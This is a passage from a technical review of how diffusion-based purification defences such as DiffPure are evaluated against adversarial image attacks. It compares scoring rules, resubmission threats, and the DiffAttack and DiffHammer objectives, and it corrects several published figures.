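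They proved this for a simple case in which two classes of numbers are centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift any number by 1. The undefended classifier classifies 84.1% of the numbers correctly, and 59.4% of those correct answers survive the attack. Adding random numbers with a mean and variance of 1 lowers accuracy to 71.1% but raises the surviving share to 70.4%. Retraining on the noisy data raises accuracy to 76.0% but lowers the surviving share to 65.8%. Taking a majority vote over many draws returns both figures to their original values.

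The gain comes only from the choice of measure. Multiplying the two percentages gives 50% in every case, so the classifier always gets half of all inputs right under attack. The noise in this example therefore doesn't improve robust accuracy as defined for DiffPure.

The example leaves out the feature that matters most for diffusion purifiers, which is that the best perturbation changes from draw to draw. In the example, the attacker's best move is always to push the number towards the other class, whatever the noise. The supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* nevertheless applies the argument to DiffPure. On this argument, noising disrupts the classifier and denoising repairs the disruption, so a perfect reverse process would leave the classifier as vulnerable as before. Gao and colleagues could not test this, because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10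 images took several hours on their hardware. They were right to suspect that DiffPure's original evaluation was too weak. But Liu and Wei's measurements show that denoising compresses perturbations, even when the noise is known, rather than simply restoring the input.

Hill and colleagues argue instead that a fair evaluation should test the classifier's average output over all draws, which is deterministic, and that both attacker and defender should use enough samples to approximate it. The result then doesn't depend on luck, and EOT attacks the classifier that the defender actually uses. Denoised smoothing also relies on many draws, and averaging them supports a proof of robustness. DiffPure uses a single draw, and Liu and colleagues note that the loss for one draw can be steep even if the average over draws is smooth.

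Designers have responded in opposite ways, some of them by adding randomness. Liu and colleagues gave DiffPure extra noisy sampling steps, which raised its robust accuracy under EOT from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. Nguyen and colleagues built NADD on the conjecture that more noise misleads attackers who have to estimate gradients. A better score after such a change could mean that purification is stronger or only that adversarial examples are harder to find, and only a fixed-noise test can distinguish the two.

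Others try to do without randomness. Liu and colleagues retrained the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, which improved accuracy even when the attacker knew the noise. Liu and Wei recommend purifiers that compress strongly while keeping clean images recognisable. *PurSAMERE* describes a fully deterministic purifier and gives the attacker its random number generator and seed, so its robustness cannot depend on secret noise. However, the attack used to test it relies on BPDA, which has badly overstated the robustness of other purifiers.

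## One purification, the worst of several, or a vote: how attacks are scored

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so the classifier can give the same attacked image different labels on different runs. Researchers turn the image's probability of error into a score in different ways, and the scoring rule can affect the result as much as the attack does. With one classifier and one type of attack, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 17.19% under one rule and 39.45% under another.

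### Four scores for one attack

Say that a purification fails when the classifier mislabels its output. For attacked image $j$, let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if purification $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let $y_j$ be the true label and $c_j$ the most common label over $N$ purifications. On $S$ test images, the scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{single-purification} &= 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} A_{1j}, &
\text{average} &= 1 - \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} A_{ij},\\
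\text{worst-of-}N &= 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} \max_{i} A_{ij}, &
\text{majority-vote} &= 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[c_j \neq y_j].
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image after 20% of purifications. The image survives one purification with probability 80%, but it survives all ten of ten purifications with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A vote over ten purifications almost always labels it correctly. The table gives the chance of survival, in per cent, for several failure rates.

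| Failure rate per purification | One purification | Ten without a failure | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 90 | over 99.9 |
| 20% | 80 | 11 | 99.4 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.1 | 62 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.01 | 37 |

The last column follows Kassis and colleagues' rule that an attack on a vote succeeds only if more than half of the purifications fail. If a five-five tie counted as an error, the 99.4% would be 96.7%. But an image that fails 60% of the time does slightly worse under a vote of ten than under a single purification, and worse still under larger votes.

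The single-purification and average scores have the same expected value for a given set of attacked images, but the average is less noisy. Kassis and colleagues object that a few fragile images can dominate the average, but this seems wrong, since no image can change it by more than $1/S$. They also call the single-purification score statistically invalid. One purification tells us little about any one image, but over several hundred images it gives an unbiased estimate of how often a system that purifies once will be right.

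These two scores don't show how the errors are spread across images. A single-purification score of 50% could mean that half the images always fail and the other half never do, which makes the worst-of-ten score 50% as well. It could also mean that every image fails half the time, which makes the worst-of-ten score 0.1%. Wang, Fu and colleagues make the same point in their slides for *DiffHammer*, where they say a single evaluation is suitable only if each image's failure rate is 0 or 1.

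### Attackers who can try again

The worst-of-$N$ score applies to an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, named this threat the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. While resubmitting the image, the attacker needs no gradients and sees only the returned label.

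Their argument compares a random classifier with a version that always uses the same noise. If an image fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, the random version survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$. The fixed version gives the same answer every time, so its chance of survival stays at $1-p$, which depends only on the original choice of noise. Resubmission therefore lowers the random version's chance of survival whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

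Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input and comes with a proof of robustness. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The random version lost accuracy as the number of attempts grew, even when each vote used 100 copies, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level. Repetition alone caused the loss, because the test images carried no adversarial perturbation.

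They concluded that defences should avoid randomness where possible, and that designers who do use it should also test a deterministic version. Their evidence on DiffPure is weaker. Under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy when it reused one noise seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when fully random. They inferred that most of the robustness comes from denoising rather than randomness. But 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so the attack had little effect. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although the reverse SDE adds fresh noise at every step. Later fixed-noise attacks reduced the accuracy of similar purifiers to between 17% and 24%.

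Those later results complicate the advice. Fixing the noise removes the risk from resubmission, but it also lets the attacker optimise against noise that doesn't change. An attacker who learns the noise can do much more damage than one who only resubmits. Lucas and colleagues' comparison of repeated attempts doesn't cover this case, because their attacker resubmits an image without optimising it.

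Some systems limit the number of attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that uses face recognition for access and allows five tries. They argue that a defender who expects up to $M$ submissions should purify each test image at least $M$ times, and they support this with a theorem. If $n$ out of $N$ purifications failed, an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $M$ submissions is

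$$\binom{N-M}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

This is the probability that $M$ purifications picked at random from the $N$ include none of the failures. With two failures in 20 purifications and $M = 10$, the probability is 24%. Raising the observed success rate to the tenth power would give $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and this method tends to give estimates that are too high. No unbiased estimate exists when $N$ is smaller than $M$. With $N = 1$, the observed success rate is either 0 or 1, and raising it to any power changes nothing. The image in the worked example would therefore score 80% on average, although its true chance of surviving ten submissions is 11%.

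The difference between scoring one purification and scoring the worst of several depends on how many images fail only some of the time. In Wang, Fu and colleagues' tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 46.3% of the attacked images failed only some of the time, and a single evaluation overstated robustness to an attacker who submits the same image ten times by 17.9 percentage points.

Resubmission also weakens the case for putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. One such classifier in Wang, Fu and colleagues' comparison had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on its own. It is deterministic, so resubmitting the same input doesn't help an attacker. With DiffPure in front of it, robust accuracy under PGD was 53.30% on average and 36.32% when scored by the worst of ten purifications.

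Ten attempts is a reasonable limit for a login page but too low for many other services. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing senders can retry as often as they like if the filter keeps no record of earlier attempts. Any image that the defense sometimes fails to stop will then get through eventually, so it is more useful to measure how many attempts that takes.

### Defenders who can purify several times

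Kassis and colleagues argue that a single purification overstates robustness and that the worst of $N$ understates it, because one unlucky draw decides the result. They propose a majority vote instead. But the vote measures a different system, in which the defender purifies every image several times. The other three scores all apply to a system that purifies once, under different assumptions about the attacker. A good majority-vote score is therefore not evidence that DiffPure, as Nie and colleagues designed it, is robust.

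Such a system may be practical. On an A100 graphics processor, Kassis and colleagues purified a CIFAR-10 image once in 5.29 seconds, ten times in parallel in 6.54 seconds and 128 times in 26.53 seconds. They recommend ten purifications as a default and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed. For ImageNet, one purification took about seven seconds and eight took about 25. Extra copies on CIFAR-10 presumably add little time because the processor has spare capacity. In a busy service that already fills its processors with different users' images, ten copies would take closer to ten times as long as one.

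An attacker can also beat a vote by resubmitting the same image. The image that fails 20% of the time is misclassified by a vote of ten with probability 0.64%, but an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. A vote of 128 would get this image wrong less than once in a billion attempts, but larger votes don't help with images that fail more than half the time.

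Wang, Fu and colleagues also object that voting makes a random defence behave more like a deterministic one and may lose some of the benefit of randomness. An attacker facing a vote has to find a perturbation that works for most draws. This is harder than causing one failure, but averaged gradients are best suited to this task.

### DiffPure under the stricter rules

Kassis and colleagues scored DiffPure under both rules, using AutoAttack, 256 test images per dataset and the usual $\ell_\infty$ limits. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a WideResNet-70-16.

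| Dataset and classifier | Gradient | $N$ | Worst of $N$ | Vote of $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 10 | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | full | 1 | 35.16 | 35.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | full | 10 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | full | 128 | 17.58 | 47.72 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | full | 8 | 12.11 | 29.69 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | full | 8 | 21.09 | 32.81 |

Majority voting separates strong attacks from weak ones more clearly than taking the worst of several purifications. With $N = 10$, switching from BPDA to the full gradient lowers the majority-vote score by 33 points and the worst-of-ten score by 16. The worst-of-ten rule helps weak attacks because it needs only one failure, and purification sometimes fails by itself.

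On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scores 27 points below the best adversarially trained model in Nie and colleagues' comparison, even with a vote over ten purifications. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight, it is about ten points behind for WideResNet-50-2 and roughly level for DeiT-S.

The worst-of-ten test is stricter than its name suggests, because an image may have to survive 1,000 purifications. The attack makes up to 100 updates, purifies the current image ten times at each one and stops at the first failure. If the image's failure rate stayed at 1%, it would survive ten purifications about 90% of the time, but it would survive 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts. The $N = 1$ row is also stricter than an ordinary single-purification score, since the image can fail at any of 100 checks. That probably explains much of the gap between 35.16% and the 46% to 49% measured under other strong attacks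 when researchers purified only the finished image.

*DiffHammer* uses a similar procedure and reports the lowest score from any update. Wang, Fu and colleagues say this leaks no information, because each check uses noise the attack has not seen. That is true of each check, but picking the lowest of 150 scores still favours noise that happens to hurt the defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows how large such effects can be in a small test on 64 images that a nine-step diffusion purifier had initially handled correctly. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 of 100 updates and fell to 21.9% at its lowest, while a worst-case measure gave 14.1%.

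The worst-of-$N$ score rose by one image when the number of purifications per check went from ten to 128, although Kassis and colleagues describe a consistent decline. With 128 purifications per check, 17% of images went through as many as 12,800 purifications without a failure, so their failure rates must be very low even under attack. DiffPure evidently protects these images well, at least from this attack, and the rest fail at least occasionally.

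Kassis and colleagues compare their 17.19% for DiffPure with an earlier full-gradient result from *DiffHammer*, which they list as 36.91%. They appear to have swapped two entries, because *DiffHammer* reports 36.91% for GDMP and 31.05% for DiffPure. The improvement is therefore about 14 points instead of 20. It can't be credited to better gradients alone, because the earlier attack used PGD and the later one used AutoAttack, and *DiffHammer*'s version of DiffPure took larger denoising steps.

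A second comparison has a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues' corrected AutoAttack, which purifies each candidate image 20 times, left DiffPure with 56.25% on a WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues describe this check as counting an image as broken if any of the 20 purifications fails. They ran 20 updates, scored the final images by that rule and measured 30.86%. They present this as a 25-point improvement due to their gradients.

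The two figures probably come from different scoring rules. Liu and colleagues used the 20 purifications to choose the most damaging candidate, and their result almost matched their ordinary PGD score. A worst-of-20 score would be that close to an ordinary one only if very few images failed on some purifications and passed on others, and Wang, Fu and colleagues found that nearly half do. For GDMP, Kassis and colleagues attribute a figure of 40.97% to the same check, which is identical to Liu and colleagues' plain PGD result. Much of the 25-point gap therefore probably comes from the difference in scoring.

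With the same WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure scored 35.16% when Kassis and colleagues made 20 updates and then purified each final image 20 times. Checking ten purifications at each of up to 100 updates lowered the score to 17.19%. The drop is due partly to the longer attack and partly to the repeated checks.

### Clean accuracy under the same rule

In their worst-of-$N$ results, Kassis and colleagues scored clean and robust accuracy by different rules. They list a clean accuracy of 89.06% beside the 17.19%, but they purified each clean image only once. They explain that this matches ordinary use, where the defender purifies once and the attacker can keep trying. That is a fair description of what users and attackers would experience. But the 72-point drop does not measure the effect of the perturbations alone, because clean images would also fail more often if they had to be classified correctly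 after each of ten purifications.

For comparison, Wang, Fu and colleagues tested a DiffPure classifier without any attack and found an average accuracy of 90.98% and a worst-of-ten accuracy of 76.56%. Measured from that baseline, the attack accounts for about 59 points of the drop and the scoring rule for about 12. This split is rough because the two groups used different test images and purifier settings. The rule's share may be larger, because attacked images were purified up to 1,000 times and a fair baseline would purify clean images as many times.

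The effect is much stronger where the classes are harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Wang, Fu and colleagues found that unattacked accuracy fell from 53.18% on average to 26.52% in the worst of ten purifications. On a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it fell only from 97.03% to 95.31%. A low worst-of-$N$ score on a difficult dataset may therefore reflect the purifier's mistakes on unattacked images more than the effect of attacks.

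The majority-vote results don't have this mismatch. With a vote over ten purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.02% on clean images and 39.45% under attack. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight, accuracy fell from 77.02% to 29.69% with WideResNet-50-2 and from 77.34% to 32.81% with DeiT-S. The attack can still stop the first time a vote misclassifies the image, so these scores are also somewhat lower than a single new vote on each finished image would give.

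### What the size of the test set can support

Most of these scores come from a few hundred images. For a robust accuracy $q$ measured on $S$ randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{S}}.$$

For a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points with 512 images, 3.1 points with 256 and 1.6 points with the 1,024 that Liu and colleagues used. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the interval for the majority-vote score of 39.45% is about 33% to 45%.

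Kassis and colleagues left out error bars, saying they would take too much computation. That is true of repeated attacks, but the uncertainty from the choice of images can be calculated from the formula without further runs. Some newer work includes it, such as *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which prints an interval beside each score.

This error is much smaller than the main differences in Kassis and colleagues' results, including the gap between the worst-of-ten and majority-vote scores, the gap between BPDA and the full gradient, and the 27-point deficit against adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The corrected 14-point difference from *DiffHammer*'s PGD result is more than four standard errors. The 4.3-point gain from a vote of ten over a single purification is too small to distinguish from chance, but the gain of more than 12 points from a vote of 128 is probably not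 chance.

When two attacks run on the same images, whether a gap between them could be due to chance depends on the images where their results differ. Kassis and colleagues rightly attribute a gap of 1.17 points, or three images, to chance. Even if those were the only disagreements, all three would favor the same attack by chance one time in four. Their argument is weaker when they also attribute to chance a seven-point gap in worst-of-ten scores between their standard attack and their corrected version of DiffHammer's. That gap is 18 images, with 44 surviving one attack and 26 the other, and chance would produce a gap that large at most about one time in thirty.

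The same caution applies to Nie and colleagues' original result. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure beat adversarial training by 5.4 points, which is slightly less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

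## Attack objectives made for diffusion purifiers

Most attacks on DiffPure try to make the classifier mislabel the purified image, on average over the purifier's random draws. DiffAttack adds to this objective a loss that disrupts the denoising, while DiffHammer instead concentrates on the random draws that are easiest to exploit. Both looked stronger than standard attacks in their original evaluations, but most of the advantage disappeared when Kassis and colleagues reran them with corrected gradients.

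### DiffAttack: disrupting the denoising

Kang and colleagues were concerned that gradients would vanish or explode when backpropagated through thousands of layers. Gradients from a loss on the classifier's output must pass through all of those layers, whereas those from a loss computed partway through denoising have a shorter path back to the input. Their attack, DiffAttack, computes such intermediate losses by comparing each partly denoised image with the input at the same noise level. It does not use the classifier for these losses because the classifier was trained on clean images and would not work well on partly denoised ones, and training a separate classifier for every noise level would take too much compute.

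Let $x_t$ be the input noised to step $t$, and $x'_t$ the image that the reverse process has reached at that step. The attack maximises

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{dev}}, \qquad L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\;\mathbb{E}\,d(x_t, x'_t)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $d$ is a distance between images and $w(t)$ weights the steps. Kang and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and gave equal weight to steps spread evenly over the process, which worked better than using only early or only late steps.

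They concede that the extra loss, $L_{\text{dev}}$, does not improve the gradient of $L_{\text{cls}}$. They expect it to help because a badly reconstructed image is more likely to be misclassified. But $L_{\text{dev}}$ contains no information about classes, so it may also reward changes that don't affect the classification. Nie and colleagues had already found that attacking the purifier alone was less effective than attacking it together with the classifier.

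A theorem is meant to justify the loss. Let $q_t$ and $q'_t$ be the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ for an attacked image with perturbation $\delta$. The theorem bounds their total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

$$D_{TV}(q_t, q'_t) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s_\theta(x,t) - \nabla \log q'_t(x)\|^2 + C_1} + \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-C_2\|\delta\|^2}} + \epsilon_{re}.$$

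Here $C_2 = 1/(8(1-\bar\alpha_t))$, $C_1$ depends on the noise schedule and the size of the scores, and $\epsilon_{re}$ is the reconstruction error on clean images. Kang and colleagues argue that an attack that increases the distance between the two distributions must also raise the first term, which measures the score network's error.

At the usual CIFAR-10 settings, this does not follow. If the attacker changes every colour value by 8/255, the middle term is about 1.41 at $t^* = 0.1$. The left side cannot exceed 1, so the inequality holds even if the score network makes no error. The same is true for an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.5 at $t^* = 0.075$. The case for the loss therefore depends on the experiments.

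Kang and colleagues built the attack into AutoAttack, with 100 updates and 20 gradient samples per update. The table compares DiffPure's robust accuracy (in per cent) under this attack and under the earlier adjoint attack.

| Dataset and limit | Classifier | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64 | 46.88 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29 | 45.31 |
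| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 82.81 | 71.88 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 81.25 | 75.00 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58 | 64.06 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 80.60 | 70.31 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 40.93 | 28.13 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39 | 31.25 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 43.18 | 32.81 |

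The falls are large, up to 26 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 13 on ImageNet, but they don't show the effect of the new loss alone. DiffAttack also keeps optimising images that the classifier already mislabels, and its paper describes computing exact gradients by checkpointing. Kassis and colleagues, however, state that the DiffPure runs still used the adjoint method. If they are right, the loss and the longer optimisation account for more of the falls.

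The paper does not include a run with $\lambda = 0$, which would have shown what the loss contributes. Robust accuracy was 54.69% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 46.88% at $\lambda = 1$ and 53.12% at $\lambda = 10$. These differences may be noise. Kang and colleagues describe a test set of 512 images and an average over three seeds, yet all nine DiffAttack scores in the table are multiples of 1/64. With 512 images, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a hundred million. If the scores come from only 64 images, their standard error is about six percentage points, and the gap between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ is five images.

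Attacks without the extra loss did just as well under the main $\ell_\infty$ limit. Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with ordinary PGD and surrogate gradients, and Li and colleagues later measured 45.83% with PGD and exact gradients. But exact gradients alone were not enough. Li and colleagues point to another attack from 2023 that also computed them by checkpointing but used too few updates or gradient samples.

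DiffAttack's best result is under the $\ell_2$ limit, where it reduces accuracy to 64.06%, 15 points below Lee and Kim's PGD result. A later test did not reproduce this advantage. Wang, Fu and colleagues ran DiffAttack under the same limit against a WideResNet-70-16 and measured an average accuracy of 79.92%, compared with 78.38% for PGD. The original paper reported 70.31% for DiffAttack.

### DiffHammer: concentrating on the vulnerable draws

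Wang, Fu and colleagues started from a different problem. A perturbation that works for one draw of the noise often fails for another. Suppose one perturbation fools the classifier on 60% of draws and a very different one fools it on the other 40%. A compromise between the two might fool it on none. The attacker would do best to pursue only the 60%, but EOT's averaged gradient pulls towards the compromise. They call this the gradient dilemma.

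The problem arises because EOT averages the loss over draws instead of counting the draws that fool the classifier. When a draw is already classified correctly, making the classifier more confident lowers the average loss but doesn't reduce the attack's success rate. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that averaging can be less effective than targeting one group of draws if each group's loss has a single peak and the peaks are far enough apart. A neural network's loss has many peaks, so the theorem shows that averaging can fail but not how often it does.

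DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of draws that a single perturbation can fool. Each update has four steps:

1. Purify the current image ten times, and record each draw's loss $L_i$ and the classifier's gradient $g_i$ at the purified image.
2. Find one shift $\Delta$ of the purified images that would fool the classifier on as many draws as possible, by maximising $\sum_i \sigma(L_i + \Delta^\top g_i)$. The function $\sigma$ converts a loss into a probability of misclassification.
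3. Give each draw the weight $q_i = \sigma(L_i + \Delta^\top g_i)$, so that draws the shift would not fool count for little.
4. Combine the gradients using these weights, carry the result back to the input, and take an ordinary attack step.

The selection is cheap because it uses only the classifier's gradients. The expensive part is carrying ten gradients back through ten purifications. DiffHammer avoids this with what its inventors call gradient grafting, which combines the gradients first and sends the total back through one representative draw:

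$$\sum_i q_i\, J_i^\top g_i \;\approx\; \hat{J}^\top \sum_i q_i\, g_i.$$

$J_i$ is the purifier's Jacobian for draw $i$, and $\hat{J}$ is the Jacobian for the draw whose gradient would most help fool the classifier on the other draws. The approximation works well. Using all ten Jacobians lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points but took about ten times as long. Leaving out the purifier's gradient, as BPDA does, raised accuracy by 27 points.

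The table shows DiffPure's percentage accuracy in Wang, Fu and colleagues' own tests. Each attack had up to 150 updates. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 8/255, average | CIFAR-10 8/255, worst of ten | ImageNette 4/255, average | ImageNette 4/255, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 | 58.98 | 50.78 |
| DiffAttack | 57.60 | 33.79 | 53.12 | 46.09 |
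| PGD | 52.73 | 31.05 | 54.30 | 46.88 |
| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 | 38.36 | 31.25 |

DiffHammer beat PGD by an average of ten points on CIFAR-10 and by 16 on ImageNette, and it came close to its best CIFAR-10 result within 20 updates. DiffAttack did worse than plain PGD on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, PGD and DiffHammer were nearly equal, at 53.30% and 53.65%. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that this is because adversarial training shrinks the gradients of many draws towards zero, so they no longer conflict with the others.

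Their results also suggest that selecting draws is not the main source of the gain. They tested two methods designed to make adversarial examples transfer between models, one that randomly transforms the input and one that smooths the gradient. Neither selects draws, but they lowered DiffPure's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.64% and 45.04%. Their improvement over PGD was about three-quarters of DiffHammer's. Two other transfer methods, which try to reduce the variance of the gradient, lowered accuracy only to 50.55% and 59.12%.

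Wang, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why draws fall into groups. They suggest that an attacker who wants a cat to look like a dog could aim for any of several breeds, and that different draws favour different breeds. They support this with a two-dimensional simulation in which each class has two separate clusters.

### Both attacks with corrected gradients

According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer's code computed surrogate gradients incorrectly, which affected both attacks in its comparison with PGD. They rebuilt DiffAttack and DiffHammer on their own gradient module and compared them with a standard AutoAttack that used the same module. The table gives robust accuracies, in per cent, on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-70-16.

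| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, vote of ten | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| DiffAttack | 15.63 | 39.45 | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| DiffHammer | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

The three attacks perform indistinguishably against DiffPure under a majority vote. This undermines the original motive for DiffAttack, because a loss with a shorter gradient path should have helped if vanishing gradients had been holding back the standard attack. Vanishing gradients may matter less than Kang and colleagues feared, partly because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient that shrinks evenly gives the same step unless it rounds to zero.

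On ImageNet, the extra loss seems to have weakened the attack. With DeiT-S and a vote of eight, DiffPure kept 42.21% accuracy under DiffAttack and 32.81% under the standard attack. The gap of 24 images is a little over two standard errors, even if one treats the two scores as independent. The worst-of-eight score was also higher under DiffAttack, at 25.00% against 21.09%. Kassis and colleagues did not report DiffHammer results on ImageNet, where its original advantage had been largest.

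They conclude that neither special objective offers any advantage and that both can be counterproductive. This conclusion is fair for DiffAttack but too strong for DiffHammer. A majority vote is the wrong test for an attack designed to give up on some draws. Reliably fooling 40% of draws does not win a majority vote, but it almost always produces at least one failure in ten draws. On DiffPure, DiffHammer had the lowest worst-of-ten score, seven points below the standard attack's, a gap that chance would rarely produce. On GDMP it had no such advantage, and it did nearly nine points worse than the standard attack under a majority vote. The DiffPure result still gives evaluators some reason to try DiffHammer if they care about attackers who resubmit images.

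### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Kassis and colleagues also explain theoretically why standard attacks suffice. The usual argument for purification is that an ideal purifier returns images that are common in nature and close to the input, so it should rarely return an adversarial one. According to their Theorem 3.1, an attack that backpropagates through the purifier optimises the whole reverse process, modifying the score network's weights until the outputs follow an adversarial distribution.

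Taken literally, that is wrong, because the attacker never changes the weights. The paper writes the weights as a function of the input $x$, but only the images that enter the network depend on $x$. The proof itself is sounder than the wording. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of images in one reverse run, $z$ the last of them, and $M_y(z)$ the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. The attacker wants to increase

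$$Q(x) = \int \big(1 - M_y(z)\big)\, p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau.$$

The input affects $Q$ only through $p(\tau \mid x)$, the probability of each reverse path. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x Q = \int \big(1 - M_y(z)\big)\, \nabla_x\, p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau = -\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_x M_y(P_\xi(x))\big].$$

In the middle expression, the classifier's output is a fixed weight, and the attacker gains by making some reverse paths more likely than others. The expression on the right is the ordinary EOT gradient. The proof shows that the two are equal and that averaging over enough runs estimates them accurately.

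This is correct, but it applies to any smooth random preprocessing step, including one that only adds noise. It also doesn't establish Kassis and colleagues' claim that the attack targets the score network instead of the classifier. By the chain rule, the right-hand expression contains both the classifier's gradient and the purifier's, so the attack uses both.

The theorem also does not imply that the attack will succeed. A purifier that erased every small perturbation would satisfy the theorem, but its gradient would be zero, and no attack using perturbations that small could work. Experiments must measure how far real purifiers fall short of this ideal, and their low scores under strong attacks are evidence that they do.

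Other objectives can still be useful despite the theorem. With a correct gradient, the attacker knows how to improve the current image slightly, but a search of 100 noisy steps can still end at a poor perturbation. The proof also uses the probability $M_y$ as its loss, which stays between 0 and 1, whereas the gradient dilemma comes from losses that can keep falling on draws the attacker has already given up on. Kassis and colleagues say that their result extends intuitively to other losses, but the proof does not cover them.

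An experiment by Kang and colleagues gives better evidence that attacks work through the purifier. They made adversarial images against DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, then tested them on DiffPure with other classifiers. Accuracy was 37.28% with WideResNet-50-2 and 39.62% with DeiT-S, only six or seven points higher than under direct attacks. (The paper labels this a CIFAR-10 test, but the classifiers and the ResNet-50 scores match its ImageNet results.) DeiT-S has a very different architecture from ResNet-50, so much of the images' effect probably comes from how they affect the shared purifier. However, adversarial examples can also transfer between classifiers without a purifier, and the experiment did not measure how much this contributed.

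### Smooth perturbations outside the usual limits

DiffPure's majority-vote score on CIFAR-10 remained well above zero under all these attacks. Kassis and colleagues then adapted a watermark-removal method into a new attack. Standard attacks alter each pixel separately, which tends to produce fine, grainy patterns. The new attack spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, so they are mostly low-frequency, and it learns where in the image they are least noticeable.

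The attack must keep the image within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, with no $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ limit. LPIPS compares the features a trained neural network extracts from two images and is meant to reflect how different they look to people. The table gives majority-vote scores, in per cent, with 128 votes per image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, clean | GDMP, attacked |
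|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19 | 2.73 | 93.36 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19 | 3.13 | 92.19 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 72.54 | 0.00 | 73.05 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02 | 0.00 | 71.88 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 77.34 | 0.00 | 75.00 | 0.39 |

Even in the best of these results, only eight of 256 images were still classified correctly. With the same classifier and a vote of the same size, DiffPure had kept 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial training did not help. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, apparently tested with DiffPure in front of it, scored 0.78%.

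Kassis and colleagues attribute the result to the purifier's noise, which they argue easily masks changes to single pixels but not smooth ones. The noise alone cannot account for this, because independent Gaussian noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency. The denoising step is a more likely cause. Liu and Wei had found that purifiers shrink a perturbation least in the directions in which natural images vary most, and natural images vary most at low frequencies. A diffusion model is therefore likely to preserve a smooth change in shading.

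The size of the perturbations may matter as much as their smoothness, because the attack can change colour values by more than 8/255. Kassis and colleagues do not report the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ size of the changes. They also did not test smooth perturbations within 8/255 or grainy ones under the LPIPS limit, either of which would have helped to separate the effects of size and smoothness.

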